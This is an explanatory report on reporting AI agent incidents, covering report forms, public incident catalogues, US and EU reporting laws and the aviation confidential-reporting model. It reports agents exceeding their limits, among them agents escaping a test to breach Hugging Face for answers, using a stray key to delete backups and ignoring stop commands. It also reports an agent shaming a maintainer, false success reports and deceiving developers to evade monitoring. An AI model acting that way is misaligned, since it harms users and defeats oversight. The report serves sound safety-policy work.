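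The developers they consulted wanted to know the model, its version and how the user had reached it, for example through a website or through another company's product. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. FLARE-AI also has optional fields for a session identifier, steps to reproduce the problem and the rate at which it occurs. It allows anonymous reports, as did only 3 of the 12 systems surveyed. Anonymity could help users who are embarrassed about having auto-run on.

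The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. In the Documents-folder case, the user could have sent one report to both Cursor and the model's developer, if Cursor had identified the model. The design also lets recipients send the reporter status updates, but nothing requires them to.

Vendors could accept statistical evidence of faults that appear only some of the time. Longpre and colleagues cite a trial at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, where participants received documents describing what a model was meant to do and submitted statistically valid reports of flaws. An independent panel settled disputes. A similar process for agents could accept a report of an error that occurs in 1% of runs if the reporter showed that the rate was real. Few people affected by a failure would have the time or money to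 run hundreds of tests, so the vendor would have to run them, starting from a single transcript.

FLARE-AI's usefulness for ordinary users is still uncertain. Its trial users were security researchers reporting flaws they had already found, and Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates to future work.

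## Public catalogues of agent incidents

When a user reports an agent failure to a vendor, the report usually stays with the vendor or in a forum thread that few other people read. Anyone else who wants to learn from these failures has to rely on incident catalogues, which are public collections drawn mostly from news, posts and bug reports. Four catalogues cover much of what the public knows about agent failures. They find cases in very different ways, but none can include a failure until someone makes it public.

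### How an incident enters each catalogue

The AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, covers harms and near harms from every kind of AI. Anyone can submit a case, and the editors also look for cases. Most entries cite press articles, but some cite a first-hand account. In mid-November 2026, its home page showed notices from Slovenia's medical chamber, a Japanese city and a New York medical college, and case numbers had reached 1828.

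Few of the entries involve agents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 entries added from May to July into ten themes and put only 11 (7%) under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Several of those 11 concern criminals who used AI to attack other people's systems. One of the few accidents happened to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, whose agent ran on the open-source framework OpenClaw and tried to delete Yue's emails despite commands to stop. This happened on 23 February, more than two months before the entry was added.

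The number of entries on a topic can depend more on what an editor chooses to look into than on how often incidents happen. After seeing reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards. The batch contained at least 15 entries about Kosovo, more than the whole agent group. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of frequency.

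The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* relies on software instead. It takes articles from Event Registry, a news-collecting service, and AI writes a summary and labels for each event. In early December, it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. Many are hazards rather than accidents, including six of the nine entries dated 2 December. One of those six is for Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction.

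The monitor's labels are also a poor way to count agents. For example, an OECD entry about Meta's social media platforms rates their recommendation systems as "High-action autonomy". A search for highly autonomous systems would therefore return news feeds along with agents.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued incidents specifically involving AI agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, legal records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needs a source the researchers could open and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked such support.

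The registry defines its subject broadly, including physical machines that act autonomously and cases where AI was only the target or where a person acted on its output. Of its 487 records, 285 describe a disclosed weakness or a demonstrated attack, and only five of these involved real harm. Only 38 records (8%) describe a generative AI system that took the action itself with no attacker involved, the closest match to an agent deleting the wrong folder.

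The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which searches social media. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe its prototype. It looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. The process had four steps:

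1. A keyword search of X found 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, used a word that suggested scheming or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read these, including any screenshots, and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. Only 895 scored 5 or more.
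4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

Claude had instructions to assume an ordinary mistake when in doubt. Ordinary mistakes score below 5, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder because of a mistyped path shouldn't count. On 52 test posts, Claude agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence or some doubt about credibility.

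The observatory has continued to count incidents since then, and had recorded more than 1,600 for the year by late August, according to *Los casos de IA fuera de control se duplican* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

| Catalogue | How it finds incidents | Size | Share involving agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions and editors' research | Numbering at 1828 in mid-November 2026 | 7% of entries added from May to July, including cybercrime |
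| OECD monitor | Software that reads the news | About 19,565 in early December 2026, including hazards | No clear figure |
| Agent Incident Registry | People searching 17 kinds of source | 487 in early September 2026 | All, broadly defined; the system itself acted in 78% |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Language models that filter posts on X | 698 in the first five months; over 1,600 in 2026 by late August | No clear figure, since it also covers chatbots |

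Other projects reuse the same records. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to classify entries from the AI Incident Database. The classification makes the entries easier to analyse but adds no new incidents.

### Checking records against their sources

Wang and colleagues assembled their own catalogue before rebuilding any incidents. Six rounds of web searches produced 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They confirmed 168 records as written, corrected 76, could not confirm seven, and found that two conflicted with their sources.

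One of the two was the Swedish television deletion, which turned out to be human error. Catalogues miss most agent failures, but they can also include failures that agents didn't cause. A story about months of work lost weeks before a show's release spreads quickly, and the correction may never reach everyone who repeated it.

Accounts of an incident sometimes conflict. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a 13-hour outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, after Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon denies that the agent took down AWS and blames misconfigured access controls, according to sources that Wang and colleagues cite. Both accounts could be partly right, since an agent with narrower access might not have been able to delete the environment, but a catalogue's editor still has to decide whether to count the outage as an agent incident.

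Two catalogues can also list the same incident but give different causes. In February 2026, a user on X asked an agent for 4 SOL, a small amount of cryptocurrency, and received a huge number of another token. Shaffer Shane and colleagues value the transfer at about $270,000 and say that the user manipulated the agent. Wang and colleagues value it at $441,000 and attribute it to an amount in the wrong unit. An engineer who read only one of these accounts would either work on resistance to manipulation or add a check on amounts, depending on which one it was.

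Of the 253 incidents, 199 met the conditions for rebuilding, one of which was that an action chosen by the agent had caused the harm. The 199 consist of 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 28 incidents from vendors' evaluations, 10 attack campaigns and 72 incidents that did harm in the wild. Of these last 72 incidents, 62 had no attacker and 32 involved data loss.

Both catalogues show that serious accidents happen, but neither can show what share of all harm they cause. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 86% of their cases, which suggests that accidents do much more harm than attacks. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, generative agents took an action that led to real harm in 81 cases, and 34 of these (42%) had no attacker. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Wang and colleagues exclude agents that did what a malicious owner wanted and count attack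 campaigns separately. Attacks may also be undercounted, because people quickly notice a missing database, whereas someone who steals data has good reason to leave everything in place.

### Which failures get in

Catalogues are biased towards failures that make a good story. The highest-scoring incident in the observatory's first five months, and the only one to score 8 out of 9, involved an agent that had offered code to Matplotlib, a popular software library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him. Few people would share a screenshot of an agent quietly duplicating a cloud database, though that can cost the user more money.

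An incident is also more likely to be catalogued if the victim has an audience. The deletion of Yue's emails appears in both the AI Incident Database and Wang and colleagues' catalogue, and one of the observatory's examples seems to be the same case. Two other widely reported deletions affected SaaStr, a community for software founders, and DataTalks.Club, which runs courses for data professionals. An accountant who lost as many emails as Yue might tell a few colleagues, but the loss would not be recorded in any catalogue.

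Well-known products also get more attention. Wang and colleagues catalogued 53 incidents involving products from Anthropic, 50 from OpenAI, 22 from Google and 17 from Cursor. These numbers probably reflect how many people use each company's products and how openly users discuss them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals also include incidents from their own evaluations, so a company that publishes its failures can look worse than one that doesn't.

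A single publisher can distort a catalogue in the same way. In the registry, one security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Excluding them raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 31%.

Kumar and colleagues searched in English and relied partly on English summaries for events elsewhere. They didn't record the language or country of each case, so nobody can tell from the registry how much this matters. The Kosovo entries suggest it could matter a lot, because they appeared only after someone looked at the local press. The OECD monitor has entries from many countries, but it still includes only incidents reported in the news.

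Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that confidentiality may also stop professional developers from sharing transcripts. A small failure on a hobby project may therefore be more likely to appear in a catalogue than a large one at a bank.

The registry contains almost no near misses. Of its 92 failures with no attacker, including those of physical machines, 87 led to real harm. A plausible explanation is that people rarely publish an account of a deletion that failed or that they reversed in five minutes. It seems very unlikely that agents cause harm in 95% of the cases where they do something dangerous.

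The catalogues also miss many failures that are already public. Al Hasan and Biswas found 547 failures in the issue trackers of 13 coding systems, more than the total number of records in the registry. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the observatory's 698 incidents. Researchers can use the overlap between two catalogues to estimate how many incidents both have missed, but only if they account for biases in what each one records.

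### What a rise in entries can mean

The number of entries in a catalogue, like the number of failure reports in issue trackers, can rise without agents failing more often per session. Suppose people run twice as many agent sessions, victims become 50% more likely to post about a failure, and the share of these posts that the catalogue finds rises by a third. The number of entries would quadruple with no change in the failure rate.

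Most of the catalogues are growing. Atherton counted 108 new entries in the AI Incident Database over three months in a February roundup, and 109 over the next three in a May roundup. The database gained 148 entries from May to July, but some of those came from working through older cases.

Wang and colleagues counted 13 agent incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 between January and October 2026. Incidents with an attacker increased much less, from 50 to 59. Growing interest in agents should have raised both counts, so the difference is some evidence that accidents really did become more common. But 28 of the 90 incidents without an attacker did no harm in the wild, and most of those must have come from vendors' own evaluations. The public learns of such incidents only if the vendor or its testers publish them, so part of the rise may be due to greater openness.

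The observatory's researchers tried to distinguish a rise in misbehaviour from a rise in attention to it. They identified 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter increased 1.7-fold and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction increased 1.3-fold, so more talk about misbehaving AI can't explain the whole increase in incidents.

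Neither comparison measures how much people use agents, though. OpenClaw and several more capable coding models came out during those five months. Users may also have become better at posting convincing screenshots. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use, more capable models and changes in reporting could all have contributed.

Monthly figures need similar care. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June. But the observatory had already found 319 in the month to 12 March, so either the number fell sharply by June or the observatory changed how it counts cases. If the number fell, the July increase would partly be a recovery from a low June figure.

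Measuring incidents as a share of AI news can reverse the trend. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This doesn't show that AI has become safer, because the volume of AI news can grow much faster or slower than AI use.

Better data could separate the explanations:

- If vendors published the number of sessions for each product, researchers could see how much of a rise came from use.
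- Checking a random sample of sessions, including ones that nobody complained about, would give a failure rate that doesn't depend on who speaks up.
- Running the same tasks on old and new models would show whether the models themselves behave worse. Wang and colleagues' rebuilt incidents allow this.
- Running one unchanged search over old and new posts, and counting by the date of the event, would remove the effect of better searching and of delays in adding entries.

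A model could pass the test on identical tasks and still do more damage than its predecessor, because users trust it with more. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that people approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. A random sample would therefore need to record what each agent could access.

Researchers could also track incidents that almost always become public, such as outages of large websites, because the number reported depends little on people's willingness to post. If these incidents increased faster than the number of sessions, that would suggest that agents were behaving worse or had broader access.

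### What the records leave out

The OECD record of the PocketOS deletion names Cursor and Claude Opus 4.6, which is more than many records do. It lists the industries and people affected and the types of harm, but contains no prompt, approval setting, harness version or transcript. It describes the agent deleting all the backups but omits that Railway recovered the data. It also lists real estate among the industries, probably because the AI that labelled the record misinterpreted the word "rental".

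Careful editing can't supply facts missing from the original source. Kumar and colleagues' registry has a field for the tools each agent could use, and it is "unknown" in all 487 records. For 390 of them, the sources contain no information on whether any safeguard worked. A deployer would therefore learn very little from the registry about whether approval prompts prevent deletions.

Wang and colleagues found that reports seldom include the model's version, the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the tool output from just before the harmful action. Some of their attempts to rebuild incidents failed because such details were missing. According to Ezell and colleagues, incident reporting that relies on public data also leaves out sensitive evidence, such as an agent's browser history and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts).

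Sometimes the source deliberately leaves out the model's name. In incident 1828 of the AI Incident Database, agents that the testing firm Trajectory Labs was running in safety evaluations tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI didn't name any model or developer in its account because it hadn't verified which were involved. This avoids blaming the wrong company, but the developer can't tell from the record that its model needs attention.

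The observatory collects transcripts as links to shared chats and as screenshots. A shared link shows a long stretch of the conversation, and the user can't alter it. But coding agents usually work outside chat windows, so their sessions tend to reach X as screenshots, which people can fake. Even a genuine screenshot typically shows only the moment that shocked the user. An engineer looking for the cause may need the part from an hour earlier, when the agent misread the task or found a key it shouldn't have used.

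## Legal reporting duties and confidential reporting systems

Incident catalogues contain only failures that someone has made public. California, New York and the European Union have adopted laws that require companies to report failures of advanced AI they would rather keep private. But these laws mainly concern disasters, so if a coding agent deletes a small firm's database, probably nobody has to tell an AI regulator. Aviation has a confidential system in which pilots voluntarily report their own mistakes, and parts of it could work for agents.

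### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

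- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm. This means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
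- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

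The report can be very short. The state asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The public can't obtain these reports through records requests, but officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized annual summary. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face fines of up to $1 million for failing to report.

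Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. The definitions in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) match California's, but the deadline is much shorter. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it reasonably believes that one has occurred. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Illinois has adopted a similar law, also with a 72-hour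 deadline and a 2027 start.

A breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how high this threshold is. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. In August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local.

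Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, are less certain but think the duty arguably didn't apply. Since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, only the deception category could cover the breach. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, and the test wasn't designed to provoke an attack on a real company, but it would be hard to show that the breach demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They also point out that the law is circular, because a developer may need a full investigation to decide whether these conditions hold, yet a reporting duty is meant to reveal such information.

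### The European Union's broader definition

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident. The incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
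- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition sets no minimum for casualties or financial loss, so it could cover much smaller events than the American state laws do. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion.

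The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets specific reporting deadlines for companies that sign it. They have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The time runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

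The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the model, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then updates it at least every four weeks and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must include a root cause analysis, with the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. This is far closer to what an engineer would need than California's short statement. The company includes near misses only as supporting data, when it has noticed a pattern that seems connected to a serious incident.

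Companies that sign the code also agree to look for incidents in press reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell users how to report incidents to the company. A model provider could therefore learn of a case from a public post, such as Crane's about the PocketOS deletion, even if the victim never contacted the provider.

OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face breach, but lawyers and analysts disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta doubt that the breach meets the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, since it caused none of the listed harms. They add that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In September, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no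 formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office already knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach insufficient and opened an investigation. That claim seems premature, because Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the EU was still assessing both companies' replies. Formal investigations could begin as early as December and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

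The Act separately requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some systems used in hiring, to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days (*Article 73*, 2024). This duty won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and an ordinary coding agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

### The federal process in the United States

The US government began building its own reporting process in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website during testing. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a way for them to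 do so.

A day later, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and evaluate advanced agents. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and so undermines the limits or human oversight its operator set up. This includes incidents that affect nobody outside the developer, but excludes those caused mainly by an attacker's hidden instructions.

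The three agencies also accept reports of near misses, which they define as events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. They ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

It is unclear whether the task force's demand is legally binding. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report such events.

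### Would anyone have to report a deleted database?

Suppose a firm with 12 employees uses one company's coding agent, which runs another company's model. The agent deletes the firm's main database, and the newest backup is a week old. The firm loses $40,000 in staff time and refunds, but nobody is hurt.

| Rules | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Does this deletion count? |
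|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of the most capable models | Without undue delay; 15 days for harm to property under the code | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Perhaps, if the harm is "serious" |
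| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, not yet in effect | Providers of those systems | 15 days | National authorities | Probably not |
| US federal practices | Nobody, since they are voluntary | No legal deadline | NIST, the NSA and CISA | No, since they cover training and evaluation |

In California and New York, a loss counts as catastrophic only if it exceeds $1 billion and comes from a single incident. If the same fault in a model hit 30,000 firms on different days and cost each of them $40,000, the total would be $1.2 billion, but probably none of the deletions would be reportable. An agent's false report of success wouldn't make the incident reportable either, because the agent would have deceived its user, not the model's developer. The firm and the maker of the coding tool have no duty to report unless they have trained a frontier model themselves.

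The EU's rules come closest to covering the case. The model provider would have to decide whether a database is property and whether $40,000 is serious harm, and could reasonably answer no to either. Repeated small losses are a problem under these rules too. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents for focusing on single failures of single agents, when some serious harms build up over many events.

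If the database held personal data about people in the EU, the firm itself might have to report the loss under data protection law, which treats accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. It would then have 72 hours to notify its data protection authority, unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone at risk. But the authority would mostly examine how the firm protected its data, and would have no obvious reason to tell the model provider about the loss.

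The federal definition of a control incident would fit some deletions well. An agent that finds a stray access key and uses it to get around a restriction, as in the PocketOS case, has arguably compromised its operator's controls, while one that deletes the wrong folder has not. But both failures happened in a customer's environment, and the federal practices cover the developer's own training and testing.

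### Deadlines that start at discovery

Even with a much lower threshold, a company could report only what it knows about. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

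Most of the delay therefore seems to have come before OpenAI knew of the breach. With a 72-hour deadline, the Australian government would have learned of the breach several weeks sooner, but the agent's actions would still have gone unnoticed for about two months. Similarly, Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October.

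When an agent fails on a customer's computer, the developer may never discover the failure, so a reporting deadline that starts on discovery would never begin. Such a duty can even give a company a reason not to look for failures. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments reveal, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, the company does better to carry out fewer or weaker assessments. A reporting duty would work better alongside a duty to check a sample of sessions, at least where the developer has permission to read them.

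### How pilots report mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided hitting the mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

The crash helped bring about the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can use it to report anything they think was unsafe, including their own errors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, funds the system, but the space agency NASA runs it. The FAA had first tried to collect reports itself, but crews were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

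A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. When the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person filed a report within ten days, acted unintentionally and hasn't committed a violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't apply to accidents, crimes or cases that show a lack of competence. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude therefore has a strong personal reason to report it to NASA promptly.

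NASA's analysts read each report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped as proof of filing, and remove names and other identifying details from the rest. After that, NASA has no record of who wrote the report, so it can't tell the FAA.

If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing runway marking, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it. It also publishes a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, with pilots' accounts of what went wrong, and keeps a public database that airlines and researchers can search. NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, and researchers can't tell from the database how common a hazard is, since reporting is voluntary.

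### What nine industries do

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It classifies each system by its purpose, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the incident came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report is made. According to the paper, the FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for aviation workers.

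Wei and Heim found that few systems try both to teach lessons and to punish those responsible, because the two aims require opposite designs. People won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. A government that wants both may need two separate systems, such as a confidential one for learning and another that lets citizens prompt an audit. The AI laws in California and New York send reports to the state and allow its attorney general to sue over violations, so they are unlikely to produce candid accounts of small mistakes.

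They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people, because each may know something the others don't. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that other sources had also reported.

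The equivalent for agents would be to accept reports from users, deployers, cloud hosts and product developers, and match those that describe the same event. Railway and Crane, for example, each had evidence about the PocketOS deletion that the other lacked.

The 91% figure may be too optimistic a guide to how often agent failures would be reported. A bird strike is easy to notice, often leaves physical evidence and is rarely the pilot's fault. An agent's mistaken deletion may have none of these features. Wei and Heim's comparison also can't show which designs work best, because they deliberately chose industries with well-developed systems and did not measure how many accidents each system prevented.

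### A confidential system for agent failures

Some features of ASRS would suit agents well. A neutral organisation could receive reports about every company's products and notice when two vendors had the same fault, as may have happened with the Windows deletions in Cursor and Antigravity. It could also publish short accounts of failures without naming the victims, which would help deployers who have never heard of the problem. If a report contained enough detail, an engineer could also try to reproduce the mistake by running the model 100 times in roughly the same situation, which NASA cannot do with a pilot.

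Users would have much less incentive to report than pilots do. A pilot who reports an error may avoid a suspension, but the user of a coding agent has no licence to lose. Users are more likely to worry about their employer, their customers or a lawsuit, and a regulator can't waive those consequences. Confidentiality would reduce embarrassment and legal risk, but reporting would still take time and bring the user little in return. Vendors could change this by offering usage credit for useful reports, or by having the agent draft the report from its own transcript for the user to check.

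An AI agent's transcript is harder to anonymize than a pilot's report, which usually still makes sense without the pilot's name and flight number. The transcript may have sensitive material on almost every page, and the details that identify the company may be the ones that explain the failure. A good compromise would be to remove secrets on the user's own machine before sending anything, but keep the model version, approval setting and sequence of commands.

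ASRS also protects people who report a close call more than people involved in an accident. A system for agents with the same rule would protect a user whose agent tried to delete a database but not one whose agent succeeded. Most known agent failures have done some harm, so the protection would probably have to extend to accidents that cost money but injured nobody.

It isn't obvious who should run such a system. NIST has technical expertise and isn't a regulator, but the federal process also sends information to the NSA, an intelligence agency, which might put off foreign companies in particular. An industry body would also have difficulties. Several leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*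 (2025) says the agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats to frontier models and dangerous capabilities, with a focus on national security and public safety. An accidental deletion in a customer's environment would rarely fit those categories, and it was unclear how much the companies were using the agreement.

### What to report and what to keep

A report is useful only if it helps someone find the cause. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups, which roughly match what different parties can fix:

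- *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, training methods, system prompt and harness.
- *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as an ambiguous request, a misleading web page or a tool with more access than the task needs.
- *Cognitive errors* are mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

One incident can involve contextual factors, cognitive errors and system factors. In the PocketOS case, the access token that could delete volumes was a contextual factor, and the agent's guess that the deletion would affect only the test environment was a cognitive error. A system factor might explain why the model acted on that guess without checking it. A report that mentioned only the token would help Railway and PocketOS, but Anthropic would learn very little from it.

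Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have access to the system itself, as well as the logs, documentation and tool information discussed earlier, so that they can distinguish these causes. They separate what an incident report should include from what developers and deployers should keep and provide when an investigator asks. A first report can then leave out the most sensitive material because investigators can still request it later.

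Incident reporting depends on someone having kept the evidence. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains the Commission's concern that signs of a serious incident are scattered and easily lost by the time a provider learns of it, so providers need to record information beforehand. The EU code's five-year retention rule applies to documentation the company has gathered for its reporting duties. It doesn't help if the company never stored a session, or deleted it before anyone connected it to an incident.

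A general duty to retain sessions would conflict with zero data retention, which many customers want for good reasons. The law could instead let the deployer keep the record under its own control and require the provider to keep only what isn't confidential, such as the dates when it changed the model or the harness. An investigator could then combine the two records. A small firm would need its record to be kept automatically, because it won't have anyone whose job is to preserve agent logs.

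### GovAI's proposals and the objections to them

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by an AI policy think tank in September 2026, argues that existing laws neither bring serious incidents to light reliably nor make sure that other developers learn from them. Even in the EU, nothing requires an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons. It makes seven recommendations:

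1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute actions to agents.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.
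7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these respond to breakouts from AI companies' own tests and would do little for a firm that has lost its database. Better attribution could help it a great deal. If every agent's request to a cloud host had carried a label with the product and model version, Railway could have seen at once that an agent had deleted the PocketOS volume. With such labels, a colleague investigating a missing table would also know not to blame the engineer whose account the agent had used.

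The proposal to include near misses is more open to the objection that reports would be burdensome and mostly trivial. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns that sweeping requirements can fail to produce useful information. He would focus reporting on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

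With agents, the number of reports could become very large. If a provider handled ten million sessions a week and one in 1,000 contained a possible near miss, the provider would have to file 10,000 reports a week. Few people would read them, and a serious warning could easily go unnoticed.

Regulators could avoid this by asking for more detail about some events than others. A provider might submit weekly counts of near misses by type, full accounts of a small random sample, and individual reports of the few that could have done great damage. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, a simple initial notice when a full report would interfere with the response, and permission to combine and anonymise cases. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit that wants a national incident database, would make reporting mandatory for the most serious events and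 voluntary for near misses. That would spare companies the most work, but near misses might then remain as rarely recorded as they are in today's catalogues.

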